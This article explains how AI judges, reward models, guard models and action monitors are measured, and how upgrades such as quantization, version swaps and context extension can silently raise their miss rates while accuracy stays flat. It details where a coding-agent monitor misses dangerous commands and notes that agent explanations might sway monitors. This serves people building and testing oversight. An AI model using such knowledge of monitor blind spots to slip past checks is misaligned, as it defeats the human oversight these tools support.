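# How Upgrades to AI Judges and Monitors Can Damage Their Judgment

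## Judges, monitors and how their judgment is measured

An overseer is an AI model that judges the outputs or actions of other models. Developers use its verdicts to train, rank, block or release those models. Overseers exist because AI systems now produce far more text and computer commands than people can read. Developers often change their overseers, for instance to let them read longer inputs or cut running costs. Any such change can alter the errors an overseer makes without changing its usual benchmark score.

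### Four kinds of overseer

A judge scores an answer or picks the better of two. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a question and two chatbots' answers and asked it to name the better answer or declare a tie. Like GPT-4, most judges are large language models (LLMs) that get their grading instructions in the prompt.

A reward model is a judge whose score another model is trained to raise. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI trained a language model on people's rankings of replies so that it could give any reply a single score. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to push a second model towards high-scoring replies. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Justice or Prejudice?* that developers also take rewards directly from LLM judges, so the distinction between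 reward models and ordinary judges is not always sharp.

A guard model is a classifier that labels a user's prompt or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, also gives a harm category when the label is "unsafe".

A monitor reads transcripts of an AI's activity and flags misbehavior. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that watches the company's programming agent. Before the agent runs a command that could do real damage, the monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands so far, then blocks the new command or allows it. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what the monitor reads because they might persuade it to make the wrong decision.

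Overseers can supply a training signal, as the InstructGPT reward model did. They can also decide whether something may proceed, such as a command in Claude Code or a model that a developer is considering for release. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) warns that biased judges could affect which medical models go into clinical use.

### Error rates and the threshold

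Recall is the share of truly bad cases that the overseer flags; the rest are misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. With TP for bad cases flagged, FN for bad cases missed, FP for harmless cases flagged and TN for harmless cases passed:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Many overseers produce a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but also flags more harmless ones. Anthropic's monitor has the same trade-off without a numerical score. Its two stages use the same prompt except for the last line. The first stage is told to "err on the side of blocking" and immediately answers yes or no. The second stage reasons about whatever the first flags before deciding. Alone, the first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless commands and missed 6.6% of dangerous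 ones. Together, the two stages blocked 0.4% of harmless commands and missed 17% of dangerous ones.

Models also differ in how they trade missed misbehavior against false alarms. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 LLMs as monitors on 3,010 cases, half of them misbehavior and half matched harmless versions. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.54), and many models did worse than another model on both measures. A monitor with a higher false positive rate therefore does not necessarily catch more misbehavior.

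Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides most of this when bad cases are rare. Suppose an agent issues 100,000 commands and one in a thousand is dangerous. (The one in a thousand is an assumption for illustration; the error rates are Anthropic's.)

| Monitor | Dangerous, flagged | Dangerous, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 83 | 17 | 400 | 99,500 | 99.6% |
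| Fast stage alone | 93 | 7 | 8,492 | 91,408 | 91.5% |
| Never flags anything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99,900 | 99.9% |

The useless monitor has the highest accuracy, and the monitor with the highest recall has the lowest. If the two-stage monitor began to miss 57 dangerous commands instead of 17, its accuracy would drop by 0.04 percentage points, which is too small to notice on a dashboard. Because dangerous commands are rare, about five in six of the 483 commands that the two-stage monitor blocks in this example are harmless.

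Recall figures for rare events are usually based on few cases. Anthropic had 10,000 real commands for measuring its monitor's false positive rate but only 52 real dangerous ones for measuring its miss rate. The monitor missed 17% of the 52, or about nine, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The miss rate also depends on the kind of bad case. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle out data, the same monitor missed 5.7%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment in which a research vendor slipped one clearly dangerous command into the coding sessions of 1,053 paid testers. The monitor blocked 89% of these commands, while the testers, approving prompts by hand, caught 13.6%. This result is a strong argument for having the monitor, but it does not replace the 17% figure, because the planted commands were blatant,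 whereas most of the misses that Anthropic examined among the 52 involved judging whether the user had really consented.

Two graders comparing answers will also agree fairly often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with human labels and found that raw agreement on the MT-Bench test set was 34 to 41 points above kappa for every judge. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with people 84.9% of the time and had a kappa of 0.51. Chance explains only part of this gap. With three possible verdicts and a chance rate of one third, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The rest is probably because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, the kind of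 small choice that can change a reported figure more than switching judges does.

### Calibration

Some overseers attach a confidence to each verdict. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the verdicts are correct. If an overseer is well calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration matters when a developer sends uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model, because an overconfident overseer will decide cases itself that it should have sent on.

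The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N verdicts into bins by confidence. For each bin b it takes the number of verdicts n(b), the share correct acc(b) and the mean confidence conf(b), and then adds up the gaps, weighted by bin size:

ECE = Σ over b of [n(b) / N] × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Take 100 invented verdicts in three bins:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap |
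|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.67 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.67–0.83 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.83–1.00 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.125. This overseer is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two. The ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's error, so these errors don't cancel. Subtracting average accuracy (75%) from average confidence (83.5%) would let them cancel and give only 0.085.

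*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. On questions drawn from public preference data, their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.07 to 0.25. The worst model gave its chosen answers an average probability of 90% but was right 67% of the time. There is less evidence on ordinary LLM judges. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) cites earlier work that found them overconfident, but Norman and colleagues had to leave calibration out of their study because most providers do not release the probabilities a model assigns to the words it writes.

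### Biases of judges

A judge can also err in a consistent direction. It may favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt (position bias), favor longer answers regardless of quality (verbosity bias), or favor its own output (self-preference).

All three biases had been described by 2023. That year, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another, and this result did much to establish LLM judges as credible. When shown two similar answers in both orders, however, GPT-4 reached the same verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 24%. The test was harsh, as even people could not always tell the answers apart. When the researchers padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of their own lists, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%. They had too little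 data to tell whether the models favored their own answers. A year later, Ye and colleagues catalogued twelve biases in a benchmark called CALM, which makes a change that should not matter, such as adding a fake citation to the worse answer, and checks whether the verdict changes.

Those judges are now obsolete, and the results on answer position are the most out of date. Lukassen and colleagues reran nine of the CALM tests on five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and on two from 2024. A judge may change its verdict when given the same prompt again, so they sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the rate of such changes. After this correction, swapping the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the 2026 judges, compared with 37 and 21 for the two from 2024. Reactions to an emotional tone or a citation had not weakened.

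Some judges still show position bias. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first slot's share of wins was from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.125 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. The last two were also among the most consistent judges on repeated runs, so a judge can be highly repeatable and still favor one position. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that, on a deliberately tricky test set, MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, a figure that includes changes due to chance.

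How AI judges treat longer answers depends partly on what the extra length consists of. Empty padding no longer helps: all five 2026 judges in the Lukassen study marked it down, even rejecting the better answer when that was the padded one. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict, though they used a single grading prompt. Ansari and colleagues, however, had eight current models rank one another's answers to 620 questions from practising physicians, and found that a doubling of length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places out of eight. The longer answers may simply have contained more medical information, but the study does not yet have physician ratings to check this. Models also differ. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five judges tended to favour longer answers and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to favour shorter ones, but all five preferred the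 longer answer when it was more complete.

Self-preference is the most disputed of the three. Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, to control for the answer's quality. All eight judges favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average and by almost three for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges did not know who had written each answer, and telling them reduced the effect slightly. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues removed differences in writing style by having ten models pick story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 ready-made sentences and then grade the selections. In blind grading, self-preference disappeared once the analysis controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges whose scores barely varied.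 Both results make sense if judges favor a familiar writing style rather than their own authorship. However, labeling a selection "your own" instead of another model's raised its score by about 0.4 on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had made it.

### Five ways developers change an overseer

*Context extension* adapts a model to read longer inputs than its original training covered. Developers want it because the record of an agent's work can be tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read) long. Yang, Hu and colleagues included only open models that could read at least 32,768 tokens.

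*Quantization* stores the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in fewer bits, so that it needs less memory and usually runs faster.

*Distillation* trains a small model to reproduce a large one's outputs, which can make it affordable to check every action instead of a sample.

*Fine-tuning* continues training on chosen examples, typically to cover a domain, language or type of input that the overseer handles badly.

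*Version replacement* is a switch to a newer model, either because it is more capable or because the provider has withdrawn the old one. Providers sometimes make the switch themselves by updating a hosted model without telling its users.

Cheaper judges can save a lot of money, but their side effects can be hard to foresee. In the Lukassen study, the median 2026 LLM judge cost 37 times as much per verdict as the median typed decision model. Two of the typed decision models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, were built from Qwen3.8-27B, which the study also tested as an ordinary judge. Adding a note that claimed most people preferred the worse answer changed 6% of Qwen's verdicts beyond chance, compared with 26% and 27% for the other two models, even though both were slightly more accurate than Qwen without the note. The study could not determine whether the fine-tuning, the new request format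 or the missing written explanation caused the difference.

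## How an unchanged accuracy score can hide a changed overseer

After changing an overseer, a developer usually reruns a benchmark and compares the new accuracy with the old. The two figures can match even though many verdicts have changed. Some of these changed verdicts, or flips, may correct errors while others introduce them. Misses may rise while false alarms fall by the same number. Accuracy may drop sharply on a small slice of the test, such as one harm category, with little effect on the overall figure. The overseer's scores may also shift or bunch together without changing the benchmark's metric.

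### Flips that cancel

Suppose a developer sorts the test cases by whether each version of the overseer got them right, with each letter standing for a share of all cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | a | b |
| Old version wrong | c | d |

Let a be the share of cases that both the old and new overseers judge correctly, b the share that only the old one judges correctly, and c the share that only the new one judges correctly. The old accuracy is a + b and the new accuracy is a + c, so accuracy changes by c − b. The share of cases that switched between right and wrong is b + c. If b equals c, accuracy stays the same, however many cases switched.

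*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of a model's answers can change while its accuracy stays the same. If both versions have accuracy α, the share of cases that both get right can be anything from 2α − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) up to α. At 60% accuracy, that share can be as low as 20%, in which case the other 80% of answers have changed. At 90% accuracy, up to 20% of answers can change.

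The flip measure comes from *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), which compared chat models with quantized copies on seven question-answering benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than about 2 percentage points, yet up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The measure leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Counting them would have raised the multiple-choice figures by a fifth to two fifths. An overseer with only two verdicts cannot switch between wrong answers, so each of its flips either creates an error or removes one.

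On a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but a changed wrong answer becomes right only if it lands on the one correct option among the other three. The two kinds of flip still come close to canceling. Dutta and colleagues' explanation is that models are less sure of their wrong answers, so these answers change more easily. In a 4-bit copy of Llama 2 70B, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. The arithmetic is simpler for an overseer with two verdicts, because a wrong verdict that changes always becomes right. At 90% accuracy, the flips cancel exactly if a wrong verdict is nine times as likely to flip as a right one.

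In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) used public data to measure how much right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right switches cancel out in accuracy scores. The data cover 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, with models from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The median share of answers that switched between right and wrong was 12.0%, while the median net change in accuracy was 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two accuracy scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. The most extreme case was a test of 198 questions on which 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 went from wrong to right.

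Exact ties are easier to reach on such small tests. The atlas is also not a representative sample of compression, because most of it comes from models that volunteers compressed and submitted to a public leaderboard, and the rest from one vendor. The vendor's newer models changed far fewer answers (a median of 4.8%, against 13.7% for the leaderboard models), but their net accuracy changes were smaller by the same factor, so the ratio was about 5.2 in both groups. Cancellation can be even stronger between two very similar models. When Singh compared pairs of 4-bit copies made from the same original by different methods, the median ratio across eight tests was 12.7.

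The evidence that comes closest to a test of an overseer is from Clef, one of the typed decision models in the Lukassen study. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) asked Clef and a compressed 4-bit copy 31,275 questions, including whether an agent should call a tool and whether a text fits its source. The copy got six fewer questions right, but 1,000 of its answers differed: 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong option to another. Compression probably did not cause all of these changes, since running the uncompressed model on different serving software changed about 155 answers.

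### Why close cases flip first

The margin is the difference between the probabilities of a model's top two options. If an overseer gives one prompt a 55% chance of being unsafe and another a 95% chance, the margins are 10 and 90 percentage points. A change that moves 6 percentage points from "unsafe" to "safe" reverses the first verdict, which becomes 49% unsafe and 51% safe, but not the second, which becomes 89% unsafe and 11% safe.

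Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, turned this idea into a way of estimating flips from the distance between two models' probabilities. The distance is the total variation (TV), where p(i) and q(i) are the old and new probabilities of option i:

TV = ½ × Σ over i of |p(i) − q(i)|

The total variation is 0.06 for both prompts above. Felicio proved that a choice can flip only if the total variation is at least half the margin. A flip required at least 0.05 on the first prompt and would have required at least 0.45 on the second.

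The proof sets a limit but does not predict how many choices will flip. Felicio measured this by comparing 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies and counting how often each copy preferred a different next token from its original. The median ratio of flip rate to average total variation was 1.05, and the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.03 therefore means that roughly 3% of choices have changed.

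Compression reports more often give the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p/q) weighted by p, where p and q are the old and new probabilities. It is harder to convert into flips. A small disturbance of size ε changes the margins in proportion to ε but the KL divergence in proportion to ε², so flips grow roughly with the square root of the divergence. Cutting the divergence to a quarter therefore only halves the flips, roughly. The conversion factor also varied fourfold across models and texts. Felicio compared pairs of copies, across different models and texts, whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. The copy with more flips had the lower KL divergence in 11% of pairs and the lower total variation in 1%.

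For small changes, the flip rate also has a simple approximation:

flip rate ≈ ½ × ρ × m

Here ρ is the density of cases with margins near zero, and m is the average size of the shift in margin. Margins are now measured as differences between log-probabilities. The formula includes a factor of one half because only a shift towards the runner-up can flip a verdict. If 2% of the cases lie within 0.1 of a tie, ρ is 0.2, and an average shift of 0.1 flips about 1% of the verdicts. The same shift would flip 3% on a test with three times as many close cases. A benchmark full of obvious cases can therefore make a changed overseer look more stable than it will be on borderline ones.

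Measurements on decision models fit this account. The questions on which the original Clef was less than 70% confident made up 17.7% of Blagojevich and Sunderland's test but accounted for 89% of the 4-bit copy's flips. Of the 19,233 questions on which Clef was at least 90% confident, only four flipped. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) reports that quantization changed 47% and 51% of near ties (token choices with margins below 0.1) in two text-generating models.

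These near ties are more common when a judge grades on a scale, because neighboring grades often have similar probabilities. In *Chinese Decision* (2026), 8-bit copies of three decision models chose the same answer as the originals about 99% of the time overall, but 96.6% to 97.1% of the time on questions answered with a score.

A developer can use the original margins to choose which verdicts to recheck. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compressed a small decision model called Laya by rounding its weights to 4 bits. When a case that flipped was paired at random with one that did not, the flipped case had the smaller original margin 91% of the time. But the method has limits. Total variation tracked flips when Khan and Tiwari rounded weights but not when they deleted layers. Felicio did not test distillation or ordinary fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can teach an overseer to reverse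 a verdict it used to give confidently.

A flip count also doesn't measure how much damage the flips do. Two methods of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B produced nearly the same flip rate, but one lowered its score on a mathematics test by 33.3 points while the other raised it by 4.8. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, offers a partial guide to where the damage occurs. When quantization flips a close decision, the model switches to its second choice, which is often a mistake it already made occasionally. Only 0.18% of failures after quantization in the study were new. An overseer that already misses a certain kind of attack may therefore miss it more often after compression.

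That last step is an inference, as is most of what this research implies for overseers. Dutta and colleagues, Rababah and colleagues and Singh studied models answering questions with known answers, and Felicio studied next-token choices. Singh excludes LLM-judge ratings from the statistical method because a rating is not simply right or wrong. The mechanism should also apply to any overseer that picks the most probable verdict, and the results for Clef support this. An overseer that reasons at length before deciding is a harder case, because one changed word early in its reasoning can alter everything it writes afterwards.

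### Misses traded for false alarms

Consider a guard model that a developer tests on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts before and after a change. Recall falls from 90% to 82%, and the false positive rate falls from 10% to 2%:

| Version | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% |
| New | 410 | 90 | 10 | 490 | 90% |

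The new version misses 80% more harmful prompts, and at least 80 of its 1,000 verdicts have flipped, but its accuracy is the same. The reason is that accuracy is a weighted sum of the results on the two groups. With π for the share of cases that are harmful:

accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − false positive rate)

On a balanced test, half the prompts are harmful (π = 1/2), so an eight-point loss in recall exactly offsets an eight-point gain on harmless prompts. Accuracy on such a test therefore counts a miss and a false alarm equally. A developer whose reviewers are overwhelmed by false alarms might welcome this change, but one who relies on the guard model to stop rare but serious attacks probably would not.

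In deployment, where harmful prompts are usually rare, accuracy can even rise while the overseer catches fewer of them. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the same change raises accuracy from 90% to 98%, but the overseer now misses 18 harmful prompts out of every 100,000 prompts instead of 10.

### Losses in a small slice

Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each slice of the test set, weighted by the number of prompts in each. Suppose 20 of 1,000 test prompts concern one type of attack, and the number that the overseer judges correctly falls from 18 to 12. Accuracy on that slice drops from 90% to 60%, but overall accuracy drops by only 0.6 percentage points. If the overseer also judged six more of the other 980 prompts correctly, overall accuracy would not change at all.

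Blagojevich and Sunderland found a mild case of this in Clef-flash, a smaller relative of Clef. In one of their tests, the model matches a customer's request to a list of intents or marks it as out of scope. In an 8-bit copy, recall on out-of-scope requests fell by 0.66 percentage points, with no measurable loss on ordinary requests. Two 4-bit copies flipped their answers on 2.0% to 2.6% of out-of-scope requests but only 0.2% of ordinary ones. These flips went in both directions, so even recall on out-of-scope requests did not measurably fall. Scoring each category of request separately reveals a concentrated loss, but a developer still has to count the flips within each category to find changes that cancel out.

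The benchmark may leave out some kinds of input, so changes in how the overseer judges them don't affect the score. Rounding Laya's weights to 4 bits changed 4.3% of its answers on questions like those in its training data and 21.4% on questions from public benchmarks, which appeared unfamiliar to the model. Khan and Tiwari note that Laya was near chance on the unfamiliar questions, so many of its choices there were probably close. The gap may be smaller for an overseer that handles new material better, but a benchmark of familiar cases would still not measure it.

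### Scores that shift, reorder or bunch together

Many overseers give a score, and a developer may summarize the scores with an average or a ranking metric instead of accuracy. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, use a simple model to separate three ways in which such scores can change. The score of an item x is:

s(x) = g(w·z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is a list of the judge's assessments of x on separate criteria, such as correctness and clarity. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, and w·z(x) is the weighted sum. The offset b raises or lowers every item's total, and g is an increasing function that converts the total into the reported score.

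In an *origin change*, b changes and all the scores shift in the same direction. In an *order change*, the relative weights in w change and some items switch places in the ranking. In a *resolution change*, g becomes so flat that different items get nearly the same score.

In the example below, an invented judge grades five answers in whole numbers. The old version counts correctness twice and clarity once, with b = 0 and g leaving the total unchanged. The origin change sets b to 1. The order change counts correctness once and clarity twice. The resolution change divides each total's distance from 7 by ten before rounding.

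| Answer | Correctness | Clarity | Old score | After origin change | After order change | After resolution change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Average | | | 6.6 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

The origin change doesn't alter the ranking, so a benchmark based on picking the better of two answers would give the same result as before. But if the developer accepts answers that score 6 or more, D now passes. The developer can fix this by subtracting 1 from each new score or by raising the pass mark to 7.

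*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports much the same problem in real overseers. A guardrail probe is a small classifier that flags prompts by reading a language model's internal activations. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model without changing the probe or threshold. In 10 of their 18 main tests, the false positive rate at least doubled, and in another it fell by half or more. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

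The usual ranking metric, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged, however many prompts cross the threshold. The scores did not all shift by exactly the same amount, because their spread changed as well as their average.

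The order change in the table does the reverse. The average stays at 6.6, but A falls from first place to fourth. Recalibration cannot fix this, because any increasing conversion of the old scores would keep A above C, and the new judge puts C above A. Even an arbitrary lookup table would fail on a larger set, because answers with the same old score can get different new ones. An answer with 3 for correctness and 1 for clarity would have tied with C at 7 under the old judge, but it now gets 5 while C gets 8. Zhang and Yang proved in general that if the new weights are not a multiple of the old ones and the items are varied enough, some pairs must switch order. A developer who wants the new judge's ranking then has to score the items again.

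The resolution change raises the average score by only 0.4, but the new judge gives all five answers a 7, so they all pass and the scores cannot be used to choose between them. Recalibration cannot recover differences that are no longer in the scores. The new judge would even do better on a consistency test, because it always gives the same score.

A milder form of this problem appears in working LLM judges. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the wording, while others made changes that human annotators agreed should alter the verdict. With thresholds set to keep verdicts the same on at least 90% of the wording edits, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of those edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have altered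 it. The study did not compare old and new versions of a judge, but it shows that a judge can score well on a stability test while missing most meaningful changes.

Confidence can also change while most verdicts stay the same. When Khan and Tiwari deleted six of Laya's layers, only 0.9% of its answers to familiar questions changed, but its expected calibration error rose from 5.9% to 39.2%. Rescaling the model's scores by a single fitted constant reduced the error to 3.6%. Blagojevich and Sunderland, however, predicted that quantization would damage calibration before accuracy, but their results for Clef-flash did not support this.

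Real changes can combine all three types, and a developer cannot observe z(x) or w directly. A new version may also assess the same answer differently on each criterion, which the model leaves out. The types are still useful because each produces a different pattern in the scores. Zhang and Yang replaced three judges with newer versions and found that a different type dominated each change.

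## Extending the context window

A model's context window is the longest input it can read. Extending it can make an overseer worse at judging the short inputs it used to handle well. The overseer can also accept long inputs but judge them badly. Developers need separate tests for these two problems, because a benchmark of short cases cannot detect poor judgment of long ones, or vice versa.

### How a model keeps track of position

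Many language models represent word order with rotary position embeddings (RoPE). For each token, the model computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key. How well one token's query matches another token's key determines how much the model uses the second token when it processes the first. RoPE groups the numbers in each list into pairs, treats every pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle that depends on the token's position m:

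angle = m × θ(d), where θ(d) = 10,000^(−2d/D)

Here d is the index of the pair and D is the length of the list. Because RoPE rotates queries and keys in the same way, position affects a match only through the distance between the two tokens.

Each pair has a wavelength, the number of tokens it takes to complete a full turn. If D is 128, the wavelengths run from about 6 tokens to about 54,000. The fast pairs help the model tell neighboring tokens apart, while the slow ones indicate roughly how far apart distant tokens are. In a model trained on inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, the slowest pairs never complete a turn during training, so longer inputs rotate them to new angles. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) uses this to explain why such models fail beyond their training length.

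### Position interpolation and YaRN

Position interpolation squeezes the positions of a long input into the range the model was trained on. *Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples* (2024) explains that the model treats the token at position m as if it were at m/s, where the scale factor s = L′/L is the new window length L′ divided by the original length L. (The YaRN paper misprints m/s as s × m.) Stretching a window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens gives s = 4, so the token at position 100,000 gets the angles of position 25,000.

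The drawback is that neighboring tokens now look closer together. The fastest pair now turns only 14 degrees from one token to the next, down from 57, which makes local word order harder to read. According to Peng and colleagues, earlier models that used position interpolation degraded beyond a scale factor of about 8, even after fine-tuning.

YaRN reduces this damage by slowing down only the pairs that need it. Let r be the number of full turns a pair makes within the original length. For Llama models, Peng and colleagues leave a pair alone if r is above 32 and divide its speed by s if r is below 1. In between, they blend the two:

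new θ = (1 − γ) × θ/s + γ × θ, where γ = (r − 1)/31

For a model with an original length of 4,096 tokens and a scale factor of 4, this gives:

| Wavelength of the pair | Turns in 4,096 tokens (r) | γ | New speed as a share of the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 64 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 512 tokens | 8 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| 8,192 tokens | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

YaRN also multiplies all query–key match scores by a constant, which concentrates the model's attention on the best matches. For Llama models, the recommended constant is (0.1 × ln s + 1)², or about 1.30 when s is 4. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that YaRN works in many models but needs tuning.

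If a developer fixes s at 4, both adjustments apply even to a 500-token prompt, altering the angles and concentrating attention when the original model could read the prompt without either change. Peng and colleagues warn that a fixed scale factor may reduce performance on inputs shorter than the original context length.

The alternative is dynamic scaling, which recalculates the factor for each input of length l as s = max(1, l/L). Up to the original length, s is 1 and neither adjustment has any effect. If the developer has not changed the model's weights, its verdicts on short inputs should therefore stay the same. Whether YaRN affects an overseer's short-input verdicts can depend on this one configuration setting. Dynamic scaling does complicate the serving software, which usually stores the keys of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The software must store the keys before rotation,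 because every token's angles change when s changes.

Users of a hosted model may not know which configuration is answering them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes a bug that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming window of one million tokens. The bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. According to InfoQ (2025), the share reached 16% in the worst hour after a change in load balancing. Many users saw no change, which made the fault harder to diagnose. Two other bugs were degrading answers in the same period, so the incident does not show how much harm the long-context configuration did. It also involved a general-purpose model, not an overseer.

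### Long-context fine-tuning

After adjusting the positions, developers often train the model further on long texts, updating its weights to make the correct next token more likely at each point. Peng and colleagues trained Llama 2 models for 400 steps, each on 64 book excerpts of about 64,000 tokens. To extend the context window to 128,000 tokens, they changed the scale factor again and trained for another 200 steps on excerpts of the same length. Both rounds together used less than about 0.1% as much text as the original training.

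Such training teaches a model to continue long books, which is quite different from judging an answer or spotting misbehavior. Developers can instead train an overseer on long judging tasks with known verdicts. Both kinds of training change weights that the model also uses for short inputs, so dynamic scaling no longer guarantees that its verdicts on those inputs stay the same. The overseer may lose some of its earlier abilities, as can happen with any fine-tuning.

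### A reward model that got worse at short inputs

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on Con-J-Qwen2-7B, an overseer that picks the better of two answers and explains its choice. The researchers extended this reward model's context window from 32,000 tokens to 128,000. They made one version with YaRN and the other by training the model on existing training examples that they had padded or cut to the target length.

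The researchers tested performance on short inputs with RewardBench, a standard benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. Both versions improved somewhat on long inputs but became significantly less accurate on RewardBench. Both also showed a strong bias related to length at 128,000 tokens, the target length.

The experiment covers only one model, and the cause of the loss is unclear. The paper's main text says the YaRN version needs no training, but its appendix describes training both versions on long preference data. The loss could therefore come from the altered positions, the training or both. Cutting examples to length could also do harm, because the cut may remove the passage that the correct verdict depends on, and training would then reward verdicts that have no basis in the text.

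### Repairing the damage

Tang and colleagues then developed a two-stage training method meant to improve long-input judgment without sacrificing short-input judgment.

In the first stage, they mixed long examples with ordinary short ones from public reward-model datasets. The long examples needed reliable verdicts, but even strong models often misjudge very long inputs. The researchers therefore built long cases from short ones:

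1. Find the passages of a long text that matter for judging the answers.
2. Give a strong model only those passages and record its verdict.
3. Put the discarded passages back until the text reaches the target length.
4. Train the reward model to give the recorded verdict on the long version.

This works when a few identifiable passages are enough to judge the case. It is less suited to misbehavior that is visible only across many small actions in a session.

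The second stage dealt with explanations that contradicted their verdicts, a common failure on long inputs. Several strong models scored each answer separately, and the researchers took the consensus as the correct verdict. They kept an explanation that agreed with the consensus as the good example and used inconsistent ones as bad examples. Training then minimized this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × (G − B) − γ)

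G is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the good judgment, and B is the same average for two bad ones. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, β is 0.5, and γ, here a target for the gap, is 2.5. The loss falls as the good judgment becomes more likely relative to the bad ones. Most examples in this stage were still short, with about 80,000 of the 86,300 coming from the two short preference datasets.

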